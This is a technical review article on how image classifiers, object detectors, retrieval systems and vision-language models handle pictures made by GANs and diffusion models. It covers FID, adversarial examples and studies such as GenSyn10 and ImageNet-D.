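# Robustness of computer vision systems to images produced by generative models

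## Background: classifiers, image generators and kinds of robustness

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which animal a photograph shows, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or whether a face matches a passport. For most of the field's history those images came from cameras, but generative models are now a second source. These models learn from a large collection of images and produce new ones that resemble it. Such a model is called a generator, and its output is a generated image, or "synthetic image" in many papers. Robustness is the degree to which a vision system keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training images.

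### Classifiers and their datasets

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (no light) to 255 (full brightness), and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier takes this grid and assigns the image one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a small dataset that researchers have used for years, has ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

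Modern classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic steps using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs one probability per label, and the probabilities add up to 1. During training, a program feeds the network a small batch of labelled images, computes a loss (a number that is high when the answers are bad) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the network assigns 0.9 to "horse" for a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.11; if it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The gradient is the set of slopes that show how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation can give a slope for each pixel, and most attacks on classifiers start from these pixel slopes.

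Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Developers keep the test images out of training, since a network could otherwise score well by memorising them. Guessing at random on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy.

ImageNet is the larger standard dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version most papers mean by the name: 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning and comparison, and 100,000 test images. The categories are fine-grained and include 120 breeds of dog. The organisers collected candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed its category. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. ImageNet is a well-labelled sample of the photographs that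 people had put online by the early 2010s. A classifier trained only on ImageNet has therefore had no training on modern generated images.

Many current systems build on a pretrained encoder, a large vision model that turns any image into a list of numbers, called its features, which other models can use. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that the features of an image lay close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. A developer with a few hundred labelled pictures can then train a very small classifier on the features. The developer can also skip that training by comparing the image's features with those of the phrases "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a deer"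 and choosing the closer phrase. DINOv3, a later encoder from Meta, learns from images without any text. Pretrained encoders give classifiers the benefit of training on a far broader collection than ImageNet, but because a great many products use the same few public encoders, an attacker can more easily get a copy to practise on.

### Two ways to generate an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. In symbols, training works on one quantity from both sides:

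$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real photographs x a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low one. If D outputs 0.9 for a photograph and 0.2 for a generated image, the sum is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), about −0.33. Training alternates between changing D to raise this value and changing G to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of image x among photographs and generated images. If p and q match everywhere, this output is ½ for every image, the value falls to −1.39, and no discriminator can do better than chance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and real generators fall short of this ideal. A common failure is for G to map many different values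 of z to nearly the same picture, so that each image looks fine but the set has little variety.

Diffusion models, which took over from GANs in most image generation, reach an image by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form that most later work builds on. Take a training image x₀, rescale its pixels to run from −1 to 1, and mix in random noise ε:

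$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

As the step number t rises from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image's weight in the mixture is 0.99995 at step 1, about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, where the image is no longer visible. Training draws an image, a step and some noise at random, gives the network the mixture, and penalises the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise drawn.

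Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the procedure subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh randomness. This repeats until step 1. The procedure uses small steps to add detail gradually, because the best single estimate from heavy noise is a blurry average of the possible images. Later models need far fewer steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models with downloadable weights, runs the procedure on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder then expands the result into pixels.

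A generator starts from random numbers called its latent code. In a GAN, the code is often a few hundred numbers, while in the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues the starting noise is as large as the image. With a GAN's weights fixed, the same code always gives the same picture, and nearby codes give similar pictures. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues show handwritten digits turning smoothly into other digits along a straight line between two codes. A person or a program can therefore adjust the code to search for an image with a particular property.

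A separate input specifies what the picture should show. A class-conditional generator takes a label such as "horse" along with the code, which determines details the label doesn't specify, such as pose, coat and background. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. The same prompt with new noise gives a new image of the same description. In any experiment with generated images, a label may be wrong because it records what someone asked for, and the generator may have drawn something else. If a prompt for a horse produced a convincing deer, a classifier that answers "deer" is right even though it disagrees with the label.

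### FID

The standard score for a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Their recipe runs the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps the features from one of its last layers. For each set it computes the mean m of the features and their covariance C, which records how the features vary and vary together. The distance is then

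$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where the subscript w marks the real images. With a single feature this reduces to something easy to check by hand. If the real images average 5 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 3, the FID is (5 − 6)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. Lower is closer.

FID is computed on sets of images, so a single image has no FID. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends it only for comparing models or versions, because what counts as a good value depends on the data and different implementations can give incompatible numbers. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that FID combines realism and variety in one number, so a generator of odd-looking but varied images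 can score the same as a generator of perfect but repetitive ones. They also construct two plainly different sets of points whose Fréchet distance is exactly 0 because their means and covariances are equal. FID also doesn't use labels. A low FID is therefore weak evidence that generated images are suitable for testing or training a classifier, though researchers often treat it as such.

### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

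A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a brown horse in a sunny field may label the same horse "deer" when it is photographed at dusk in falling snow, if the training set held mostly horses in daylight. Such an error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, which arises without anyone trying to fool the model. Someone could also make the classifier label the sunny photograph "deer" by computing a faint pattern, invisible to most people, and adding it to the pixels. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an image made or altered on purpose so that the model errs while people still see the correct label.

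Both end in the same wrong answer, but they call for different measurements. Under distribution shift the natural question is how often the model errs on average over the new conditions. For adversarial examples it is whether any permitted change to this image produces an error, however rare such changes are. A model can do well on the average and badly on the worst case. (The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" is a different matter. It refers to the contest between generator and discriminator during training, and Goodfellow and colleagues already warned against confusing the two.)

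Most research defines the permitted changes as norm-bounded perturbations, whose size stays within a fixed limit by some stated measure. The measure may be the largest change to any single value (written ℓ∞), the overall size of the change (ℓ2) or the number of values changed (ℓ0). On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, this means that no value may change by more than 8 or leave that range. The limit is about 3% of the full range, but all 3,072 values in an image can change at once, each in its own direction.

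*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual attack, projected gradient descent. The attack starts by changing each pixel value by a random amount of at most 8. It then computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and moves each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss. If this takes a value more than 8 from the original, the attack moves it back to that limit. It repeats the gradient step and this correction, for example ten times. A value that was originally 100 and started at 103 after the random change might go to 105, then 107, then 108, where it stays as long as the gradient keeps pushing it upwards.

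The limit of 8 replaces human judgement. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) state the underlying assumption that if the original image shows a horse and the change is small, the altered image must still show a horse, so no person needs to check it. Without the limit, an attacker has far more options, including images made from scratch (unrestricted adversarial examples), but someone then has to check what the images show.

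Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but, if the target returns its outputs, can submit many slightly different images and observe how the outputs change. Otherwise, the attacker can build adversarial examples against an available surrogate model and hope that they also work on the target. White-box tests are the stricter check on a defence, but black-box tests are closer to the position of an outsider attacking a commercial service, unless the service runs on a public encoder.

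### Measures of success

Suppose a classifier labels 94 of 100 test images correctly, and still labels 60 correctly after each image is attacked. Its accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Both figures are percentages of all 100 images, so an image misclassified before the attack counts against both. Robust accuracy is specific to an attack and the limit placed on it, and a stronger attack can lower it. For norm-bounded perturbations, it is commonly measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

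Other measures apply to detectors. In computer vision, "detector" has two meanings. An object detector draws a labeled box around each object in a picture, such as a horse or its rider. A detector of generated images, usually just called a "detector", outputs only a score for how likely the whole picture is to be generated, often based on faint statistical traces that generators leave.

A detector's ROC AUC is the share of pairs of one generated image and one photograph in which the generated image gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three generated images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three photographs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the generated image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. To act on the scores, an operator must also pick a threshold above which images are flagged. At 0.5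 the detector catches two of the three generated images and wrongly flags one of the three photographs, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.7 it still catches two and flags no photographs. The ROC AUC is the same at both thresholds, so a high value does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on last year's images will work on this year's.

When generated images are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag mostly real photographs. If a website receives a million photographs and a thousand generated images, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 10,000 photographs. Even if it also catches 900 of the generated images, only about 8% of the images it flags are generated.

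### The roles of a generated image

A generated picture of a horse can reach a vision system in several roles:

- as an ordinary input, when someone uploads it to a photo library or image search with no wish to fool anything;
- as a hard test, when a researcher asks a generator for a horse in a kitchen because few such photographs exist;
- as an attack, when someone searches a generator's latent codes for a horse that the classifier calls a deer;
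- as training data, when a developer adds it to the photographs from which a classifier learns;
- as a forgery, when someone passes it off as a photograph, say to sell a horse that does not exist.

Defenders can also use generative models. For example, they can use a diffusion model to add noise to an incoming image and then remove the noise, aiming to eliminate an attacker's perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

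## How vision models handle ordinary generated images

Tests on generated images that nobody chose or altered to cause errors have given very different results. In 2022 the best of ten classifiers recognised about 60% of one collection, and in 2026 the best of 17 recognised 97% of another. These figures are not directly comparable, because the collections differed in what they showed, who wrote the prompts and how many labels the classifiers had to choose from. Generated images also have effects that classification accuracy does not measure. Some search systems rank them above equally relevant photographs, and some models that answer questions about pictures make more mistakes on generated ones.

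### Low scores in 2022

Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, tested ten ImageNet classifiers, including older ones such as AlexNet (2012), on 1,862 images from the text-to-image models DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The images covered 17 categories, such as elephant, pizza and tractor. The best classifier, first trained to predict hashtags on billions of social media pictures, labeled about 60% of the images correctly. For about 80%, the right label was among its five most probable answers. Borji compared the 60% with 91%, the best ImageNet accuracy at the time. A fairer comparison is with the same classifier's ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, which leaves a gap of about 25 points.

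It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the images being generated. Borji collected them from Twitter posts and Google searches, and people tend to post striking pictures. The classifiers often failed on drawings, unusual objects and scenes with several main objects, which would be hard for an ImageNet classifier even if a person had drawn or photographed them. The scoring was lenient, counting "wall clock" as correct for "clock", but at least one category probably put the classifiers at a disadvantage. They did worst on kites, which they often labeled as parachutes, balloons or umbrellas, so the pictures presumably showed toys. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey. This can't explain much of the gap, because even if the best classifier missed every kite, leaving the category out would raise its average only to about 64%.

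Borji also tested OFA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 241 yes-or-no questions about 50 generated images. It got 77.3% right, compared with 94.7% on a standard set of questions about photographs. Borji suspected that unusual content, such as an astronaut riding a horse, caused the lower score, but acknowledged that the new questions might be harder.

A second test from the same year gave an even lower score, though the generator seems more at fault here. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, made ten images for each of 861 ImageNet categories, using dictionary definitions as prompts. The prompt for a dog began "a member of the genus Canis" and never used the word "dog". A classifier with 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet recognised an average of 4.16 of the ten images per category. The average was 7.18 for buildings but only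 2.72 for animals, and the classifier recognised none of the images in 162 of the 376 animal categories. Given only a definition of a black-footed ferret, a generator may well draw some other animal, and Stöckl concluded that Stable Diffusion had significant gaps in its coverage of animals. The count also included some plain black images that Stable Diffusion's safety filter had substituted for blocked pictures.

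### GenSyn10

Khan, Anwar and Hassan ran a much more controlled test in *GenSyn10* (2026). They generated 60,000 images in the ten CIFAR-10 categories, a third with each of FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, all released in late 2025. They built the prompts from a template that combined a subtype, an action, a setting, a viewpoint and lighting, so a prompt might describe a white horse on a sandy beach. Every prompt also specified a single main subject, natural colours and sharp focus, and a fifth added a difficulty such as partial occlusion or slight motion blur. They then shrank the images from 512 by 512 pixels to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32.

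They tested 17 classifiers trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs. They then trained each one further on 50,000 of the generated images (fine-tuning) and tested it again on both kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the 17.

| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Generated images | Generated images, after fine-tuning | Photographs, after fine-tuning |
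|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | yes | 98.83 | 96.86 | 99.79 | 94.50 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | yes | 98.47 | 96.71 | 99.88 | 92.60 |
| ViT-Base/16 | yes | 94.97 | 92.77 | 99.85 | 95.12 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 97.70 | 95.57 | 99.65 | 78.32 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 93.66 | 84.73 | 98.73 | 52.02 |
| DenseNet-201 | yes | 96.14 | 94.24 | 99.70 | 82.84 |
| DenseNet-169 | no | 94.05 | 85.96 | 98.97 | 64.12 |
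| MNASNet-1.0 | yes | 81.67 | 74.32 | 92.20 | 67.19 |

Before fine-tuning, all 17 classifiers did worse on generated images than on photographs, by between 1.8 and 9.1 points. The error rate of Swin-Base, the best, rose from 1.2% to 3.1%. Khan and colleagues credit the smaller losses to architecture, in particular to transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. But pretraining on ImageNet explains their results at least as well. The seven classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone lost 7.4 to 9.1 points. Of the ten pretrained on ImageNet, nine lost only 1.8 to 4.3 points, and MNASNet, the weakest overall, lost 7.4. ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, lost 8.9 points, while ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, lost 2.1. ResNet-152 is also a larger network, so the comparison isn't clean, but broad training on photographs seems to help with generated images too.

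After fine-tuning, every classifier except MNASNet scored above 98.5% on generated images. ResNet-50 scored higher on them than it had on photographs before fine-tuning, so its earlier errors on generated images probably came from their unfamiliar style, since the content was easy enough to learn. But the fine-tuning used no photographs, and ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs fell to 52%.

GenSyn10 provides little evidence about how vision models handle strange or badly drawn pictures. When Khan and colleagues found wrong content, such as bulls that HunyuanImage had drawn when asked for bullfrogs, they reworded the prompts and generated new images. They did not select images for difficulty, but replacing these images removed some of the errors that an ordinary user's images would contain.

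They also retrained the 17 models as detectors that labelled each image "photograph" or "generated". On new images from the same three generators, the detectors were right 97.3% to 99.9% of the time. When the generated images came from a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, accuracy fell to between 79.2% and 96.1%. Both tests used the same photographs, so the whole loss came from generated images labelled as photographs. ConvNeXtV2-Base missed 42% of the generated images, the most of any model, yet it had the highest ROC AUC, 0.9988. It still ranked the generated images almost perfectly against the photographs, but the threshold it used to separate them was wrong for the new generator. Resizing may partly explain the detectors' high scores. All the generated images were reduced from 512 pixels in the same way, while CIFAR-10's photographs had been reduced to 32 pixels by a different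 process, and a detector could learn that difference.

### Easy images, hard images and wrong labels

Outside CIFAR-10, generated images are often easier to classify than photographs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet categories. When the prompt was just the category name, a classifier trained on photographs was more accurate on images from newer generators. These generators tended to show the object clearly in the centre, against a blurred or plain background. Before selecting the hard images for *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured CLIP's accuracy at 94% to 96% on a large pool of generated images, compared with 75% on ImageNet.

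Adamkiewicz and colleagues used CLIP features to examine this narrowness. They measured how many generated images lay close to each photograph (density) and what share of photographs had at least one generated image nearby (coverage). Many generators had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few typical views and left out much of what people photograph. Generating images from detailed captions of real photographs improved coverage and made the images more useful for training.

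The effect extends to models that read text and images together. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces a concept in a written question with a picture of it and measures how much accuracy falls. On 376 matched questions, accuracy fell less with generated pictures than with pictures retrieved from a web dataset. The retrieved pictures often contained distracting details.

These findings are compatible with the accuracy losses in GenSyn10. ImageNet photographs are often cluttered, and the categories are easy to confuse, so a clean picture of one typical object can be easier to classify. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad categories, and good classifiers already get 98% of its photographs right. Tidier pictures can therefore improve accuracy only slightly, while any unfamiliar texture lowers it.

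A low score can also mean that the generator drew the wrong thing. To tell bad images from bad classifiers, Borji suggested training a classifier on generated images and testing it on others from the same source. If it does well, the images are probably good. GenSyn10's fine-tuning comes close to this test, and its images pass. But images from a generator that drew a bull for every bullfrog would also pass, because the new classifier would learn the mistake. Human checks are therefore still necessary, which is why Zhang and colleagues used them.

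### Object detectors

Most of the evidence on object detectors comes from researchers who use them to evaluate image generators. *GenEval* (2023) runs an object detector on generated images to check whether they contain the right objects, in the right number, colour and position. Its results matched human judgment on 91% of the 860 images where all five raters agreed. When an object detector rejected something in those years, the reason was usually an error in the image. *Gen2Det* (2023), a method for making training data, uses an object detector to discard bad objects. Most of the objects it discarded were badly or wrongly drawn, including a topping generated in place of a pizza.

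In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the original GenEval test had drifted from human judgement by as much as 17.7% on current generators. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generation, includes an audit of 227 of the method's images that GenEval had marked wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct.

As generators improve, a larger share of an object detector's rejections will be mistakes even if the detector itself does not change, so that figure does not show that detectors have become worse at reading generated images. Suppose a detector catches every bad image and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If a generator gets 40 images in 100 wrong, the detector rejects those 40 and three good ones, so 7% of its rejections are mistakes. If a better generator gets only one in 100 wrong, the detector rejects that one and about five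 good ones, so 83% of its rejections are mistakes. *DynEval* (2026) notes that GenEval's object detector often misses clearly visible objects in photographs as well as in generated images. None of these studies compares a detector's accuracy on matching photographs and generated images, so the size of any gap is unknown.

### Search systems that prefer generated images

A text-to-image retrieval system scores every image in a collection against a written query and lists the highest-scoring images first. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested whether such systems treat photographs and generated images equally. They started with Flickr30k and COCO, two datasets in which each photograph has five captions written by people. For every photograph, they merged the five captions into one prompt, generated several images with Stable Diffusion XL and kept the one most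 similar to the photograph. They then put the photographs and the selected generated images in one collection and used the original captions as queries.

The table shows how often the matching photograph, or its generated counterpart, came first in the results.

| Retrieval model | Flickr30k: photograph first | Flickr30k: generated first | COCO: photograph first | COCO: generated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
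| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 20.5% | 44.1% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 34.6% |

Xu and colleagues asked five people which image in each pair was more relevant to the query. On Flickr30k, the participants chose the photograph in 46% of cases, the generated image in 14% and neither in 40%, and the COCO figures were similar. A fair system should therefore have favoured photographs, if anything. The models' preference for generated images does not seem to come from a better match to the queries, even though the generator had worked from the same captions. The preference varies by model, from very large in FLAVA to almost absent in BEIT-3.

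Xu and colleagues looked for the cause in the features. Many of these systems compute the score by multiplying corresponding text and image features and adding the results, so anything that shifts an image's features in the right direction raises its score. They retrained VSE with a penalty whenever a generated image outscored its photograph, then compared the features before and after. The changes were similar across generated images of very different subjects. When they added the reverse of these changes to the features of photographs, the photographs moved ahead of the generated images. The similarity between the changes is better evidence for a common trace that people can't see than the effect of reversing them, because the penalty had trained the changes to lower scores, and reversing them would tend to raise any image's score.

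Research on text search, where systems can also prefer machine-written passages, suggests that training may cause the preference. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that relevance labels teach a system to treat surface features as signs of relevance, which favors generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also studies how fine-tuning affects the preference. The contrast between FLAVA and BEIT-3 would fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it on images.

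Training on generated images makes the preference stronger. As Xu and colleagues replaced more of VSE's training photographs with generated images, the model ranked generated images higher and became worse at finding photographs. *Generative Ghost* (2025) reports the same preference in video search, where it also grew with the share of generated videos in the training data. Xu and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which search engines favour generated images, developers collect more of them for training, and the next search engines favour them more. They measured the preference and the effect of training, but not whether developers' real training collections produce this cycle. Their penalty nearly removed the preference and improved search among photographs when they applied it to half of the cases in which a generated image scored higher. When they applied it to all of those cases,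 the model ranked generated images far below photographs.

### Mistakes in describing generated images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It hallucinates when it mentions something the image doesn't contain. In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested such models on photographs and on generated counterparts. They had GPT-4V caption each photograph, corrected the caption using human annotations, and generated several candidate images from it with Stable Diffusion 1.5. An automatic tool then discarded candidates with missing or extra objects.

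On POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in the image, all five models scored 0.6 to 8.1 points lower on the generated images. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 90.0% to 84.4% on the easiest version. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, its additional errors appear to be missed objects, although they describe the decline as more hallucination. Both error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, because half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed 11.2% of absent objects in photographs and 10.8% in generated images, while the share of present objects it missed rose from 8.8% to 20.5%. Qwen-VL shows much the same pattern. Some of the missed objects may have been small, malformed or absent from the picture, if the automatic tool overlooked the fault.

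Free descriptions give better evidence of whether models invent objects. On AMBER, a second test, 7.2% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned in photographs were not there, compared with 12.1% in generated images. Qwen-VL's rate rose from 6.8% to 10.0%, while mPLUG-Owl's barely changed (22.1% and 22.2%). Invented objects tended to come early in descriptions of photographs but were spread evenly through descriptions of generated images. On AMBER's questions about absent objects, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.8% for photographs to 60.2% for generated images, but Qwen-VL's rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. The right answer is always "no", and Qwen-VL answers "no" more often when the image is generated.

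Gao and colleagues suspect that the gap between results on photographs and generated images comes from the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA, the gap in AMBER's overall score was 6.41 points with a single-layer converter and 4.35 with a deeper one. But the two versions also used different language models, so the converter may not be responsible for the smaller gap.

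Newer models show no clear gap in hallucination between photographs and generated images. *HalluWord* (2026) covers six vision-language models, including Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5, with 4,500 answers each for photographs and generated images. Some hallucination appeared in 56.1% of the answers about photographs and 58.0% of those about generated images, but the share of hallucinated words was lower for generated images (7.9%) than for photographs (9.4%). The two groups had different questions, so the comparison is weaker than one using matched pairs and can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

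## Generated images as a test of robustness to changed conditions

Testing a classifier under unusual conditions requires labelled pictures of those conditions, and photographs are slow to collect. Collecting ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, required 5,982 workers. A generator can produce a picture of a bench in a swimming pool from a one-line prompt. But a classifier may score low on such pictures because the condition is hard for it, because the generator drew something other than what the prompt described, or because the researchers kept only the pictures that classifiers got wrong.

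### ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D by pairing each of 113 categories shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, 547 conditions in all. They turned each pair into a short prompt, such as "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack". Then they generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and labeled each one with the category in its prompt.

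They then ran four surrogate models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet) on the pool and kept only the images that all four mislabelled. They hoped these images would also be hard for models they had not tried. In a trial with one to eight surrogates, the accuracy of three other models fell as the number of surrogates grew, though more slowly beyond four.

All four surrogates may fail on an image because it shows the wrong object, so graduate students and then workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked these images. The workers said whether they could recognise the object in each image and whether someone could use it as that object. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed hidden checks, for example by accepting a ladle as a chair. The remaining 679 workers reached 91% agreement. The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background,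 498 the texture and 573 the material.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 12.00 | 60.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 12.64 | 55.02 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 21.90 | 46.05 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 49.65 | 29.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 71.95 | 17.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.96 | 16.81 |

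The last three models had a much easier task. They answer in free text, so Zhang and colleagues gave them two options, the correct category and the wrong one to which CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned the highest probability. Overall, LLaVA did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it scored 36% on unusual materials. LLaVA processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, which was also one of the surrogates, so both the choice of images and the wrong option targeted LLaVA's weaknesses.

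Zhang and colleagues report that the newer LLaVA-NeXT scored 64.76%, lower than LLaVA-1.5, despite doing better on other tests. That version used a different language model from LLaVA-1.5. With the same one, LLaVA-NeXT scored 72.9%, slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5.

Some of the errors show that the models rely on the background. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to an ImageNet-D image, it often returned photographs with a similar background or of an object that usually appears against it. Four training methods improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with computed corruptions such as noise and blur, but not on ImageNet-D, where its accuracy was 8.8% to 10.1% with them and 10.2% without them. Pretraining on a larger collection of photographs did improve accuracy on ImageNet-D.

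### How selection lowers the scores

Before the selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 was more accurate on these images (94% to 96%) than on ImageNet's photographs. For a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had labelled correctly, so the 4,835 in ImageNet-D are at most about 4% of the images they generated.

The two kinds of score can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers generate 100,000 images and select the 5,000 (5%) on which all the surrogates fail. Model A errs on 60% of the selected images, so its accuracy on that set is 40%. It errs on only 2% of the other 95,000. On the whole pool, it makes 3,000 + 1,900 = 4,900 errors, so its accuracy is 95.1%.

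Selection can also reverse the ranking of two models. If model B gets 30% of the selected images and 5% of the rest wrong, it scores 70% on the selected set, far ahead of model A. On the whole pool it makes 1,500 + 4,750 = 6,250 errors and scores 93.75%, slightly behind model A.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of selection from the effect of using generated images by applying the same four surrogates to ImageNet's photographs and keeping the shared failures. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on these photographs and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. LLaVA scored 41.43% and 49.65%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 65.22% and 71.96%. They conclude that generated images are about as good as photographs for finding failures that carry over to new models, which seems right. But ordinary photographs selected in the same way produce a larger fall, so a fall of 46 points is not evidence that generated images, or swimming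 pools, are especially hard for CLIP.

Wrong labels may account for some of the photographs' extra difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe human checks only for the generated images, and a mislabelled photograph is very likely to be among the shared failures. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined the 0.39% of ImageNet photographs that none of their ImageNet-trained classifiers labelled correctly, even with 324 different ways of cropping and zooming. Some were dark, blurred or misleading, and others showed several objects but had labels for only some of them. Taesiri and colleagues also built a test set from existing images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassifies at every zoom setting. Leading classifiers at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels scored below 19% on it, similar to the classifiers' scores on ImageNet-D.

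Language model researchers encountered the same problem earlier. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering a test with one model can overstate how hard the test is for that model, and that it keeps too many items on which human annotators disagree. ImageNet-D's human checks reduce the second risk. The first risk applies to CLIP and models built on it, although CLIP ViT-B/16 still beat every classifier trained only on ImageNet.

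Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that part of ImageNet-D's difficulty is specific to its images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus either 111,098 more ImageNet photographs or the same number of generated images that the surrogate models had labelled correctly. The generated images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.86%, while the photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, the difference was much smaller, with 26.12% accuracy after training with generated images and 24.78% with photographs. If the classifier had mainly learned to ignore unusual backgrounds, the generated images should have helped more on ObjectNet, so it probably also learned how Stable Diffusion depicts these 113 categories.

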